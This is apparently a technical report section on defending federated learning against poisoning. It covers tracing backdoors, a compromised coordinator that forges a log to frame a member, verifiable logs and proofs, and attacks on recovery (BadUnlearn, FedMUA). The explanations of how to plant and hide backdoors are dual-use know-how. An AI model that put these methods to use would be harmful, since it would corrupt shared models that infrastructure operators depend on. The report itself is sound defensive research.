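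The published rule for outliers can also flag a client as an attacker when its updates worked against the attack. The rule compares the outlier's ratio with the combined ratio but does not require a positive attack score. An honest distributor with an attack score of −1 and a label score of 2 has a ratio of −2, which is low enough to be flagged, even though its updates made the wrong answer less likely. The distributors would have to correct this rule, adapt the grouping to lone attackers and test the result before relying on it.

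For these reasons, a trace is better used to decide where to look than whom to expel. The accused distributor can privately search its own recordings for copies of faults that have the ripple and are labelled "no fault". If it finds none, the group could rebuild the model without that distributor's updates and check whether the new model detects the fault that the old one missed. One recording would not be enough, because a rebuilt model may differ in other ways, but a consistent change across many recordings with the ripple would be strong evidence that the distributor's updates caused the missed detection.

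### A coordinator that falsifies the log

FLForensics assumes an honest coordinator, as does any investigation that relies only on the coordinator's log. According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a dishonest or compromised coordinator can change updates, alter their weights, discard honest contributions or send different models to different clients. Clients normally cannot see how the coordinator combined their updates. They could detect some of this tampering by comparing hashes of the models they receive, since all 20 should match in an honest round.

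Recalculating the model from the logged updates would catch careless changes, but not an intruder who also edits the log to frame a distributor. Suppose an intruder controls the coordinator and adds a change P, containing a backdoor, to the shared model. Distributor 7 has a weight of 0.05, so the intruder adds 20P to its logged update. The weighted average of the logged updates then reproduces the poisoned model exactly, and FLForensics would trace the backdoor to distributor 7.

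The gateway's records help only if the intruder cannot rewrite them too. Fenoglio and Treleaven leave tamper-evident storage to other systems. The record fields they list include the result of each signature check but not the signature itself, so an intruder could enter a new hash and mark it as verified. If the coordinator also had to keep the signed requests, the intruder would need distributor 7's secret key to forge one. Without those requests, distributor 7 can produce its own copy of the update it sent, but the other members cannot tell which copy is genuine.

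## The case for records that do not depend on trusting the coordinator

Distributor 7 cannot clear its name while the coordinator keeps the only log that the other members accept. Members might accept that arrangement if one company owned every substation. It is harder to accept if the distributors compete with one another, or if they answer to different governments and the coordinator is based in only one of those countries. An accused member would then want evidence that its accuser could not have written.

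Besides intruders, the coordinator itself can be a danger. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) point out in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* that an outside company that only runs the server has no stake in the model, so it may skip updates to save computing time or sabotage them to favour one member over its rivals. Supporters of independent records therefore want evidence that no single party can alter, although they disagree on how to produce it.

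### Hash chains and signatures

The simplest method is a hash chain. Each log entry's hash is computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes and is designed so that nobody can find two inputs with the same result.

In a toy version, each entry contains a number, and the entry's hash is the remainder after dividing (3 × previous hash + number) by 101. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. Suppose an intruder later changes the second entry from 45 to 54.

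| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Content after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 81 | 54 | 90 |
| 3 | 30 | 71 | 30 | 98 |

If the intruder leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 90 instead of the stored 81. If the intruder also recalculates the hashes, the log is consistent again but ends in 98, so a distributor that noted the original final hash, 71, can tell that someone rewrote the log. The chain is useful only if someone other than the coordinator keeps the latest hash. Each distributor would store 32 bytes per round, or 6.4 KB for the whole training run.

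Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *RollupFL*, chain whole training rounds in this way:

H(t) = hash of [H(t − 1), hash of the round's update records, hash of the new model]

Each update record lists the client, the round, the time and a hash of the update. The formula fixes the coordinator's claim about which updates it combined into which model. Someone still has to repeat the calculation to check whether the coordinator combined them correctly.

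A hash chain alone would not protect distributor 7, because the intruder could enter the false update before calculating the hash. Signatures would solve this problem, as they would in the gateway's log. Each distributor signs the hash of its update with its secret key, so the intruder cannot sign an altered version. If distributor 7 did send the poisoned update, the signature would be evidence against it, and it could deny sending the update only by claiming that someone had stolen its key or taken over its server.

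Signed entries in a hash chain form an append-only log. The coordinator can add entries but cannot change earlier ones unnoticed. It can still refuse to record an update, so each distributor should insist on a signed receipt. It can also show members different histories that are each internally consistent. Members would discover this by comparing their latest hashes directly with one another.

### AuditFL: hashes on a blockchain

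A blockchain is an append-only log that many computers copy and extend under common rules, so members do not have to organise the comparison of hashes themselves. It is poorly suited to storing models because every computer would have to hold every file. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) therefore puts only hashes, payments and the state of each round on the chain. Models and updates stay in ordinary file storage, and training and aggregation happen off the chain.

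A round begins when a client reserves a place and pays a deposit, which it loses if it doesn't deliver a usable update. The client trains, stores its update and publishes the update's hash on the blockchain. After the deadline, the coordinator fetches the updates, scores and combines them, stores the new model and publishes its hash with a list of the updates it used. A program on the blockchain checks the round number, the list and the payments, but it never opens a model file.

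An auditor can then replay the round by fetching the listed updates, checking their hashes, rerunning the aggregation rule and comparing the result's hash with the published one. The auditor has to add the updates in the same order as the coordinator, because the order affects rounding and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. If an intruder had slipped an extra change P into the model, the replay would expose it.

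Balla and Lalis say that this makes wrong aggregation detectable but does not prevent it. The chain would accept the poisoned model, and the distributors would use it until someone ran the replay. The replay also requires every update to still be in storage, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted update from its hash. A coordinator that wants to leave out a rival's update can claim that it could not fetch the file. The chain would record the omission but could not check the excuse.

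The overhead is easy to predict. A complete run with N clients and R rounds needs 2 + R(2N + 2) + N transactions. Balla and Lalis confirmed this formula in tests on MNIST with up to 200 clients and 12 rounds. The largest test took 5,026 transactions. The fault detector, with 20 clients and 200 rounds, would take 8,422. The coordinator and clients would also store 4,201 models and updates, or 168 GB, the same amount as a full log without a blockchain. The hashes would add about 0.3 MB.

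The largest test used 829.7 million gas, the unit of computation on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Reserving places and publishing updates accounted for 87% of it. At the same rate, these two steps would use about 1.2 billion gas for the distributors, and the price would depend on the blockchain. Balla and Lalis used a test chain on a single machine, so their results exclude the delays of a public network. Accuracy was identical with and without AuditFL because AuditFL does not change the training. When Balla and Lalis made half of 50 clients fail in each round, the coordinator still completed every round with the remaining updates.

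Much of this design is meant for participants who do not know one another. Deposits discourage people from joining under many false names, and rewards attract participants. Twenty distributors that already know one another do not need deposits or rewards. They could keep a shared ledger on servers at several member companies or, more simply, use the signed hash chain and exchange the latest hash after every round.

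### What the blockchain contributed in RollupFL

Chowdhury and colleagues compared an ordinary log with a blockchain in a simulation. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST for 20 rounds, with 20 of the 50 clients taking part in each round. Up to 30% of the clients were malicious and either reversed their updates or tried to plant a backdoor. The table gives the results with 30% malicious clients, and the time per round with weighted-average aggregation.

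| Measure | No audit | Ordinary log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients identified | – | 65% | 95% |
| "Tamper detection" | – | 58% | 92% |
| Time per round | 44 ms | 50 ms | 137 ms |

Even at 93 ms per round, the extra time would total less than 20 seconds over the whole training run, which is trivial for the distributors, although a ledger spread across several countries would be slower than a simulated one.

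The improvement in attribution may have come from the clients' signatures rather than the blockchain. In the ordinary log, the server calculated the hashes itself, and the auditor looked for suspicious patterns, such as updates that pointed backwards. In the blockchain version, every client also signed its update. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test an ordinary log with signed updates, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

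It is unclear why either should have helped so much. Both logs named the client behind each update. A signature makes that name harder to dispute, but it doesn't help an auditor judge whether the update is malicious. The second measure has a similar problem, because Chowdhury and colleagues define tamper detection as the share of malicious updates that verification detects. The 92% is therefore not the chance of noticing a falsified log entry. Neither measure counts honest clients that the auditor wrongly accused, which is the error the distributors have most reason to fear.

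### Proving that a client trained as agreed

A signature identifies who sent an update but not how the sender produced it. A zero-knowledge proof can fill that gap by letting others verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. The client first publishes a commitment to its training data, which keeps the data hidden but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that its update is the result of running the agreed training program on the committed data.

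Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply this to language models. The trainer hashes every training example, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left, which commits it to the whole data set. It also publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules. For every training step, it proves that

- the examples came from the committed data set,
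- it calculated the error and the gradient correctly, within a stated rounding limit, and
- it changed the parameters as the published rules require.

Each proof also covers the hashes of the model before and after the step, so the trainer cannot skip or reorder steps. The trainer then merges all the proofs into a single proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in 0.18 seconds.

Producing the proofs takes far longer. On a server with several graphics processors, proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, even though the trainer adjusted only small matrices added to the model. At the lower figure, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 hours. The approximations also raised perplexity, the usual measure of a model's error in predicting text, by 2 to 3%.

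Proofs are even slower when training changes the whole network. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs that the developers of earlier systems had reported:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per training step |
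| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |

The model in the Kaizen test was almost exactly the same size as the fault detector. A distributor that takes 50 training steps per round would need more than 12 hours to prove one round and about 102 days to prove all 200. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, it is often random, and each step depends on the state left by the one before.

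Spot checks would reduce the amount of proving. The client commits to all its steps and only then learns which ones it must prove. In a simulation with 200 clients, Akgül and colleagues checked 10% of the clients' steps in each round and detected altered learning rates and the use of forbidden data with a probability above 99% within two rounds. Checking 10% of steps would cut the distributors' 102 days to about ten. But a client that cheats in a single step would escape such a check nine times out of ten, so the method is better at catching persistent cheating than one large poisoned update.

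Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a test result instead of the training. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well the committed model performs on them. They estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, based on measurements of the separate operations. This could help an outside inspector who is not allowed to see the model. The distributors already have the model and can test it themselves. Neither they nor the inspector would find the backdoor unless the tests included a ripple recording.

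### Proving that the coordinator combined the updates correctly

The coordinator can produce proofs too. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), each client publishes a commitment to its update. The coordinator then proves that it compared each update's direction with the sum's, excluded updates that fell below a similarity threshold, and correctly combined the rest. An intruder who adds P to the result cannot produce a valid proof.

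Lesaignoux and colleagues had to design their own aggregation rule, because the median and Krum rely on sorting and other steps that take a lot of computation to prove for a large model. Their rule reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points on average under several kinds of attack. At the scale they tested, the coordinator could produce the proofs, and others could check them, within minutes.

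The public proof hides which updates the coordinator excluded and how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn how close they can come to the threshold, but investigators need this information. They could still get it from the coordinator, which can read the updates it receives and reveal the one behind each commitment. The coordinator could refuse, but it could not present a different update as distributor 7's.

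If the group wants only a sum, it can use a much faster check. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) has two servers verify each other's work without either seeing the updates. Verification took 9.5 milliseconds for 20,000 values. If the time grows in proportion, the fault detector's 10 million parameters would take about five seconds per round. The guarantee fails if the two servers collude, so the distributors would want rival members or members in different countries to run them.

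### Testing the aggregation with short-lived markers

Qin and colleagues use no cryptographic proof at all. Their clients check the coordinator by planting harmless, temporary backdoors:

1. Before training, the clients secretly agree on a rotation, so that exactly one of them acts as verifier in each round. The server doesn't know which.
2. The verifier trains normally, then trains on some of its own inputs with a private pattern and a false label. It adds the resulting change to its update, multiplied by ten so that the marker survives averaging.
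3. When the new model arrives, the verifier tests it on the marked inputs. If the model gives the false label for at least 70% of them, the verifier accepts the round.
4. The other clients' ordinary training erases the marker in later rounds.

In tests on three image datasets, when the server left out the verifier's update, the marker's success rate fell to about 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes. On ResNet-18, a network slightly larger than the fault detector, the method took about one second per round, compared with 1,934 seconds for a cryptographic check called LightVeriFL.

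The chance of catching a server that omits a share ρ of the clients in k rounds is

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

If the server ignores one of the 20 distributors, ρ is 0.05, and the chance of catching it reaches 95% after 60 rounds. This formula assumes that the verifier is chosen at random in every round. Under the published rotation, each client has a turn once every 20 rounds, so a server that always ignored the same distributor would be caught within 20. But the verifier announces its verdict, and if the announcement reveals who it is, a dishonest server can ignore that distributor for the next 19 rounds without being caught.

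The markers would not have helped distributor 7. They show when an update is missing, but an intruder who includes every honest update and adds P leaves the marker in place, so the verifier would accept the round.

Markers also complicate an investigation. Every checkpoint contains the latest marker, which is a working backdoor until later training erases it. In Qin and colleagues' method, each institution finishes by training its own copy on clean data, and an operator that restores an older checkpoint to service would have to do the same. Backdoor detection tools may flag an honest verifier's marker as an attack, and a real attacker could claim that its backdoor was only a marker. The distributors could settle such disputes by having each client commit to its marker in advance.

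### Google's attested hardware and public logs

Some processors can isolate a program from the machine's owner in a trusted execution environment and sign an attestation, which is a statement of exactly which program is running. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses this hardware to train models for Gboard.

The older system trained on people's phones and used secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server. Phone owners could, with considerable effort, check that the software on their own devices applied this protection, but they could not verify what the server did.

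Before a phone uploads anything in the new system, it has a complete list of the programs that may ever process its data. The operator publishes an access policy in a public transparency log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and hashes of the software that may run it. The phone confirms that the policy is in the log, encrypts its data and ties the data to that policy. A key service, itself running in attested hardware, releases the decryption key only to machines whose attestation matches the policy.

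This stretches the usual meaning of federated learning because the training data leave the phone, though encrypted. Daly and colleagues now define the field by clients' control over their data rather than by where training happens. The distributors would have to decide whether their own rules allow uploading encrypted recordings.

The system already works at scale. For a Japanese keyboard model, Google collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of it. The older system reached 8.5 million devices in 38 days. The new system also cut the training time for an English model from two months to three weeks. So far, Google has used it for models of up to 10 million parameters, the size of the fault detector.

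Outsiders can mainly verify that the published program protects privacy by adding enough random noise to limit what the model reveals about any one device. The distributors could use the same mechanism to check which aggregation rule the coordinator used, because the rule would be part of the published program.

The distributors would still have to trust the chip makers, because the system relies on security features in AMD and Intel processors. Members in rival states might find it no easier to agree on a chip maker than on a coordinator. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware with these features has known weaknesses. For example, someone watching a machine's timing or memory use may be able to infer part of what it is processing. The operator can also supply settings while the program runs. These do not appear in the log, so auditors have to read the program to see what the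 settings could change.

The protection also restricts rollback. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206, Google's system lets it resume from the state after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because releasing a second version of the same round could reveal more about the data. The decryption keys expire too, after 30 days in one example. Under these rules, a group that discovered in round 170 that it needed to return to round 110 could not do so. Unless the policy had provided for recovery before anyone uploaded data, the group would have to ask all the honest members to upload again.

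### A correct procedure with false data

Every method so far can show that someone followed the agreed procedure, but none can show that the recordings used were genuine. *OPFL* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clients' training, explicitly excludes the case where a client faithfully runs the prescribed program on poisoned data.

The attacker can plant the backdoor in the fault detector through mislabelled data alone. It commits to a data set that includes its mislabelled ripple recordings, trains exactly as agreed and signs the update. The signature is valid, the proof of training is correct, the attested hardware runs the right program, and an auditor who replays the aggregation gets the right hash.

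Requiring clients to prove that they ran the agreed training program rules out some attacks. A client can no longer multiply its update by 12.5 or craft one to hide among the honest updates, because the program does neither. Attested hardware at the client can impose the same restriction. According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL system lets the server check which code a client ran before it accepts the update.

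A commitment also preserves evidence. If a trace later points to a distributor, investigators can ask it to reveal the recordings it committed to. The distributor can refuse, but it cannot substitute clean recordings. Without the commitment, the group would have to trust that the distributor was handing over the data it had trained on.

Infrastructure operators may be able to go further, because physical laws constrain their measurements. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these constraints to check training data from water companies that jointly train a model to recognise attacks on their plants. If 0.6 cubic metres flow into a tank with a floor area of 20 square metres and 0.4 flow out, the level must rise by one centimetre. Each plant proves in zero knowledge that a sample of its training data obeys such rules, and the coordinator rejects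 the update of any plant that cannot.

Tests of the idea used data from two physical test plants and a simulated city network. The rules rejected none of 25 honest data sets. On one of the plants and the simulated network, they also rejected every fabrication that broke the relations between sensors. Four of the seven aggregation rules tested for comparison accepted 73 to 100% of the updates computed from the fabricated data.

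Recordings of real attacks passed off as normal operation were harder to stop, because many attacks break no rule that can be checked against sensor readings. At one plant, five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks and nine rules detected 20. Even so, when the attackers adjusted their data to satisfy all nine rules, the check prevented an estimated 78% of the damage to the model's ability to recognise the targeted attacks (95% confidence interval 57 to 97%).

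The distributors could try a similar rule, that the current flowing into a healthy line equals the current flowing out. A recording of a damaged line labelled "no fault" might break this rule. Checking it requires meters at both ends of the line and at every connection in between. The rule would also miss some faults, since the distributors would have little need to train a detector if it caught them all.

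Nijsse and colleagues point out a more basic gap. Their proof covers the data that a client commits to, but nothing forces the client to train on those data. A distributor could prove that one set of recordings is physically sound and compute its update from another. To rule that out, the distributor would also have to prove its training, which would again take about 12 hours per round for a model the size of the fault detector.

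## Whether recovery removes the poison, and how that can be checked

With signed logs and proofs, the distributors can settle who sent which update. They still have to check whether the repaired fault detector is clean before they put it back into the substations. Researchers mostly use four measures for this, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### What the usual measures miss

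Test accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, kept out of training, that the model classifies correctly. It is a fair measure of recovery from an untargeted attack, because that kind of attack does its damage by lowering accuracy. A backdoor barely changes test accuracy, so the measure is a poor check on whether one has been removed, but it does show whether the repair itself harmed the model.

Attack success rate measures the backdoor directly, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Jiang and colleagues include images that already belong to the attacker's class, so their baseline is about 10%. Zhao and colleagues count only images that the model misclassifies, so a clean model scores close to zero. The distributors would need their own baseline. If a clean detector misses 4% of ordinary faults, it will probably also miss about 4% of the same faults with the ripple added.

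The bigger problem is that someone has to know the trigger to run the test. Researchers know it because they planted the backdoor themselves, but an operator has at best one or two wrong answers to work from. The engineers could copy the ripple from a missed fault onto other recordings, but they would be guessing which of its features matter, and they would learn nothing about a second backdoor with a different trigger. Small samples are also weak evidence. Even if the detector catches all 50 faults in a test with the ripple, its true miss rate on such faults could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

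Membership inference tests whether a model shows traces of particular training records. Models tend to be more confident about inputs they have trained on, so an auditor can use a model's outputs to guess whether a record was in the training data. On a balanced test, where half the records were in the training data, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues treat a success rate near 50% as a sign of more complete removal. Jiang and colleagues report a fall to 37.97% on MNIST as evidence that Crab works. On a balanced test, that would be a poor result, because an auditor could reverse every guess and be right 62% of the time. It would be a good result if the figure were the share of malicious clients' records that the test still identified as training data, but Jiang and colleagues do not make clear which they measured.

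The measure also looks for traces of individual records rather than testing how the model behaves. A detector might show no trace of any single recording from the attacker and still fail to flag faults that contain the ripple, because it learned that pattern from all the attacker's recordings together.

Measuring the repaired model's distance from a retrained model comes closest to answering the operators' question. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira et al., 2025) suggests comparing the two models' parameters, or their outputs on the remaining clients' data, and accepting the repair if the distance is below a fixed threshold. Comparing outputs on ordinary data misses a backdoor for the same reason that test accuracy does. Differences in parameters are hard to interpret because two honest training runs with different random choices also produce different parameters.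 Both comparisons also require the retraining that the faster method was supposed to avoid.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even a retrained model is a bad standard for judging recovery if some of the poisoned data remain unidentified.

Passing a test against one attack is also only limited evidence that a recovery method will work against another. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods in centralised training, found that success in removing poison varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. Its tests assumed that the owners had already identified the poisoned data. One method preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10 when removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when removing 5,000.

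### The methods compared

Zhao and colleagues compared their own method, FAUN, with three other methods and full retraining on MNIST, using 20 clients, six of them malicious. Accuracy, membership inference and attack success are percentages, and times are in seconds.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Accuracy after backdoor | Time after untargeted attack | Time after backdoor | Backdoor's attack success | Membership inference after untargeted attack |
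|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 97.3 | 124 | 124 | 0.5 | 51.9 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 90.4 | 790 | 744 | 0.5 | 58.2 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 91.8 | 490 | 490 | 1.1 | 69.3 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 93.7 | 376 | 338 | 0.8 | 57.9 |
| Retraining | 97.8 | 97.8 | 406 | 406 | 0.3 | 48.3 |

The methods rank differently depending on the measure. After the untargeted attack, FedEraser was more accurate than Crab and FedRecover but did worst on membership inference. Every method nearly eliminated the backdoor, so the methods differed there mainly in accuracy on clean data. The poisoned model had classified 97.8% of clean digits correctly, while FedRecover's replacement classified 90.4% correctly. An operator who checked only attack success would have accepted FedRecover's model despite this drop.

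FedRecover and FedEraser are meant to avoid the work of retraining, but FedRecover took nearly twice as long as retraining and FedEraser took a fifth longer.

FedRecover saves work for the clients, but it may not save time overall. On the default schedule, the clients send real updates in 42 of 200 rounds, and the coordinator estimates every client's update in the other 158. Suppose a real round takes 2 seconds and an estimated one takes 4. FedRecover then takes 42 × 2 + 158 × 4 = 716 seconds, compared with 400 for retraining. But if a real round takes ten minutes because the coordinator has to wait for the slowest client, and an estimated one takes one minute, FedRecover takes under ten hours, compared with 33 for retraining.

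Simulations on handwritten digits resemble the first case because training is quick and there is no slow network to wait for. The distributors are probably closer to the second case.

The timings Jiang and colleagues published for Crab support this explanation. On MNIST, a recovery round took 1.47 seconds with retraining and 2.67 with FedRecover, which is 82% longer. On CIFAR-10, where training is slower, a round took 12.14 seconds with retraining and 15.14 with FedRecover, which is only 25% longer.

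FedEraser's result depends more on how the testers set it up. It saves time mainly by skipping rounds, but Zhao and colleagues ran it for all 200, and Jiang and colleagues also used every round. In their tests it took about as long per round as retraining on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Goswami, Islam and Yeafi (2026), in *PrivEraserVerify*, found it faster than retraining, at 1,034 seconds against 1,807 on CIFAR-10 and 517 against 1,452 on handwritten characters. They were also promoting a rival method, so they had no obvious reason to overstate FedEraser's speed.

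Crab also did better in its developers' tests than in the FAUN comparison. On MNIST, the developers' Crab rounds took 0.68 seconds each, and Crab needed about 20 rounds where retraining needed 40, which suggests totals of about 14 seconds for Crab and 59 for retraining. In the FAUN comparison, Crab saved only 7% of the retraining time after the untargeted attack. The two teams' accuracy results agree more closely, with Crab's model about four or five percentage points less accurate than a retrained one in both teams' backdoor tests on MNIST.

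FAUN's lead needs a similar caution, because its whole advantage in time comes from stopping after 50 rounds. It took 124 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds per round, while retraining took 2.0 seconds per round. Zhao and colleagues argue that the comparison is, if anything, unfair to FAUN, because its rivals had four times as many rounds. That is true for accuracy but not for time. MNIST is an easy task, and a retrained model might have been almost as accurate after 50 rounds as after 200, but they report only its final accuracy.

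### Attackers who wait for the recovery

All these tests assume that the coordinator has expelled every attacker. Wang and colleagues studied an attack, BadUnlearn, in which some remain. These malicious clients behave honestly during training, so a detector has nothing to find. When the coordinator asks for fresh updates during recovery, they send malicious ones to try to keep the rebuilt model close to the poisoned one.

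In tests on MNIST, the coordinator expelled 20 of 100 clients after an untargeted attack and used FedRecover to rebuild the model with the other 80, of which 16 were malicious but undetected. With weighted-average aggregation, the rebuilt model's error was 24%, compared with 5% when there were no hidden attackers. When the original attack was a backdoor, it still worked on 98% of the chosen inputs after recovery. Aggregating with the median or trimmed mean kept the backdoor's success rate to 2 or 3%, but did not prevent large errors after the untargeted attack.

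The attackers did not need inside knowledge. FedRecover's error was almost the same when they knew only their own updates and had to guess the aggregation rule. The error was 12% when hidden attackers made up 5% of the clients, or about one in 19 distributors, and 89% when they made up 50%.

Recovery can leave the group worse off than doing nothing. With FLAME, the rule that filters suspicious updates, the poisoned model had an error of 6%. After FedRecover ran under attack, the error was 21%. The distributors should therefore keep the old detector until they have compared it with the repaired one.

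### How UnlearnGuard checks the estimates

Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, UnlearnGuard. After five rounds of normal training by the remaining clients, it estimates their updates from the stored history in the same way as FedRecover. But the coordinator uses a client's estimated update only if it resembles what that client sent around the same time in the original training. Otherwise the coordinator asks the client for a real update.

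One version judges resemblance by distance:

max ‖ĝ − g(a)‖ ≤ max ‖g(b) − g(c)‖

Here ĝ is the estimate for one client in round t, and g(a), g(b) and g(c) are that client's stored updates from any of the rounds t − 5 to t. The estimate's distance from each stored update may not exceed the largest distance between any two of them. Suppose the model has one parameter and the stored updates range from 0.8 to 1.1, a spread of 0.3. An estimate of 1.0 is at most 0.2 from any of them, so the coordinator accepts it. An estimate of 1.3 is 0.5 from the lowest, so the coordinator asks the client.

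The other version considers direction, because small updates can pass a distance check while pointing the wrong way. It uses the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways:

max cos(ĝ, g(a)) ≤ max cos(g(b), g(c))

If the estimate passes, the coordinator rescales it to the median length of the client's stored updates from those rounds.

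As published, this condition accepts even an estimate that points the opposite way from every stored update, because that estimate's cosine with each update is −1. If b and c may be the same round, the right-hand side is 1 and every estimate passes. A working check would require the estimate's smallest cosine with the stored updates to be at least as large as the smallest cosine among those updates. Unless the software differs from the formula, the rescaling probably contributed more to the results than the check did.

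The table gives the error on ordinary digits, in per cent, after an untargeted attack during training.

| Aggregation rule | FedRecover, no hidden attackers | FedRecover, hidden attackers | UnlearnGuard (distance), hidden attackers | UnlearnGuard (direction), hidden attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| Median | 11 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 23 | 14 | 6 |

Both versions also cut the success rate of an earlier backdoor to 1% or less. When the attackers knew the checks and adapted to them, the error was 6 to 16% with the distance version and 5 to 8% with the direction version.

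These good results may not come from the checks alone. The published procedure for UnlearnGuard leaves out FedRecover's periodic corrections, so hidden attackers have fewer chances to send anything. However, when an estimate fails the check, the coordinator uses the client's real update, which may be malicious.

For UnlearnGuard, Wang and colleagues prove the same kind of bound as the one for FedRecover, which limits how far the recovered model can be from a retrained one. The proof again requires a bowl-shaped error surface, and it assumes that the coordinator detected all the malicious clients during training. It therefore does not cover the hidden attackers that UnlearnGuard is meant to stop, and the only evidence that the method works against them comes from tests on one easy data set.

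### False requests and repeated alarms

Some groups also let members withdraw data from the model for privacy reasons, which gives attackers another way to manipulate it. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can misuse these requests to make the model misjudge chosen inputs that belong to someone else. Its example is a bank that lowers the credit rating of a rival's customer.

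The experiments used groups of 10 or 20 clients with two attackers, whose removal requests covered 0.3% of the training data. When the clients had similar data, the model misclassified an average of 89% of the targets after these removals, compared with at most 15% after ordinary ones. Average accuracy on the three data sets fell by no more than 0.8 percentage points, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have noticed little. The attack succeeded less often when clients' data differed (49 to 84%) and on real credit records (55%).

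Chen and colleagues noticed that the attackers' updates were unusually large in the first rounds of the removal, so in their defence the coordinator shrinks such updates. Reducing them to a tenth of their size lowered the attack's success rate to 15% on MNIST and 35% on purchase records, but it was still 58% on CIFAR-10. The distributors could avoid most of this risk by not acting on withdrawal requests automatically. Each member could also keep a list of recordings that the detector must get right, such as faults on its most critical lines, and test the detector on each one after every removal.

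An attacker may also target the recovery process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed for centralised training that a user can choose data that make later removal slow. Romandini and colleagues warn that attackers in federated learning could trigger one recovery after another so that training never settles. Their method, FedUP, therefore enforces a minimum gap between recoveries, for example ten rounds. If the coordinator detects more malicious clients in the meantime, it handles them together in the next recovery.

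With that gap, the fault detector could go through at most 20 recoveries in 200 rounds. These would take 20 to 60 rounds in total if each took one to three, as in most of FedUP's tests. However, poison could stay in the model for up to ten rounds after its discovery, so the coordinator should at least stop accepting the suspect's updates immediately and delay only the repair. A closed group of 20 is also a difficult target for this attack, because the attacker loses a member with each real detection. False accusations against honest distributors would keep the alarms coming with fewer losses for the attacker.

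### Who can check a recovery

Nguyen and colleagues divide the possible checkers into clients, the service provider that runs the coordinator, and independent auditors. Their framework is mainly for clients that want their data removed and so have good reason to check that it was. After a poisoning attack, the removed client is the one party whose verdict can't be trusted, so the remaining distributors or an outside auditor must check instead.

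The framework sets five goals. "Completeness" means no influence of the removed data remains, and "correctness" means the coordinator carried out the agreed procedure exactly. "Exclusivity" means the other clients' contributions survive, and "timeliness" means the work finishes without undue delay. "Reversibility" means the group can restore the earlier model, which matters if the group later discovers that it expelled an innocent member.

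There are four means of checking, and none covers all five goals.

| Means | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The coordinator ran the agreed recovery procedure on the recorded updates | Whether that procedure removes the poison |
| Attested hardware | The agreed program started in genuine protected hardware | Whether it finished without interference |
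| Shared ledger | Who requested and approved the recovery, with which settings and files | Whether the calculation was right |
| Testing the model | How the repaired model behaves on chosen inputs | How the coordinator produced it, and how it behaves on other inputs |

Proving that the recovery procedure was applied correctly does not prove that the poison is gone. Even if the coordinator proves that it applied FedUP exactly as agreed, the backdoor may remain if the attacker was inactive in the last round. Testing the model can reveal a backdoor, but Nguyen and colleagues note that tests cannot establish that the procedure was applied correctly, because a dishonest coordinator could invent the results without running the procedure. The distributors can prevent invented results by testing the model themselves.

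Some of the framework's suggested thresholds would mislead the distributors. One sign of completeness is a large drop in performance on the removed client's data, for example by more than 90%. But a properly retrained detector should still recognise most of the expelled distributor's ordinary faults, because they resemble everyone else's. For exclusivity, the suggested limit is a change of about half a percentage point in accuracy on each remaining client's test data. This limit is sensible, although an attack like FedMUA could sometimes stay within it.

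*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a server falsely claims to have removed a client. During training, each client commits to a hash of every update, using a hash function for which the hash of a sum equals the product of the separate hashes. A client can therefore check a subtraction without its original data.

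In a toy version, the hash of a number m is the remainder after dividing 2 to the power m by 101. Suppose the model's value is 7, which includes a client's update of 4. The hash of 7 is 27 and the hash of 4 is 16. If the server subtracts the update, the new value is 3, with hash 8, and 8 × 16 = 128 leaves a remainder of 27, which matches the hash of the old value. If the server keeps the old value, 27 × 16 = 432 leaves 28 instead, so the client knows the server has cheated.

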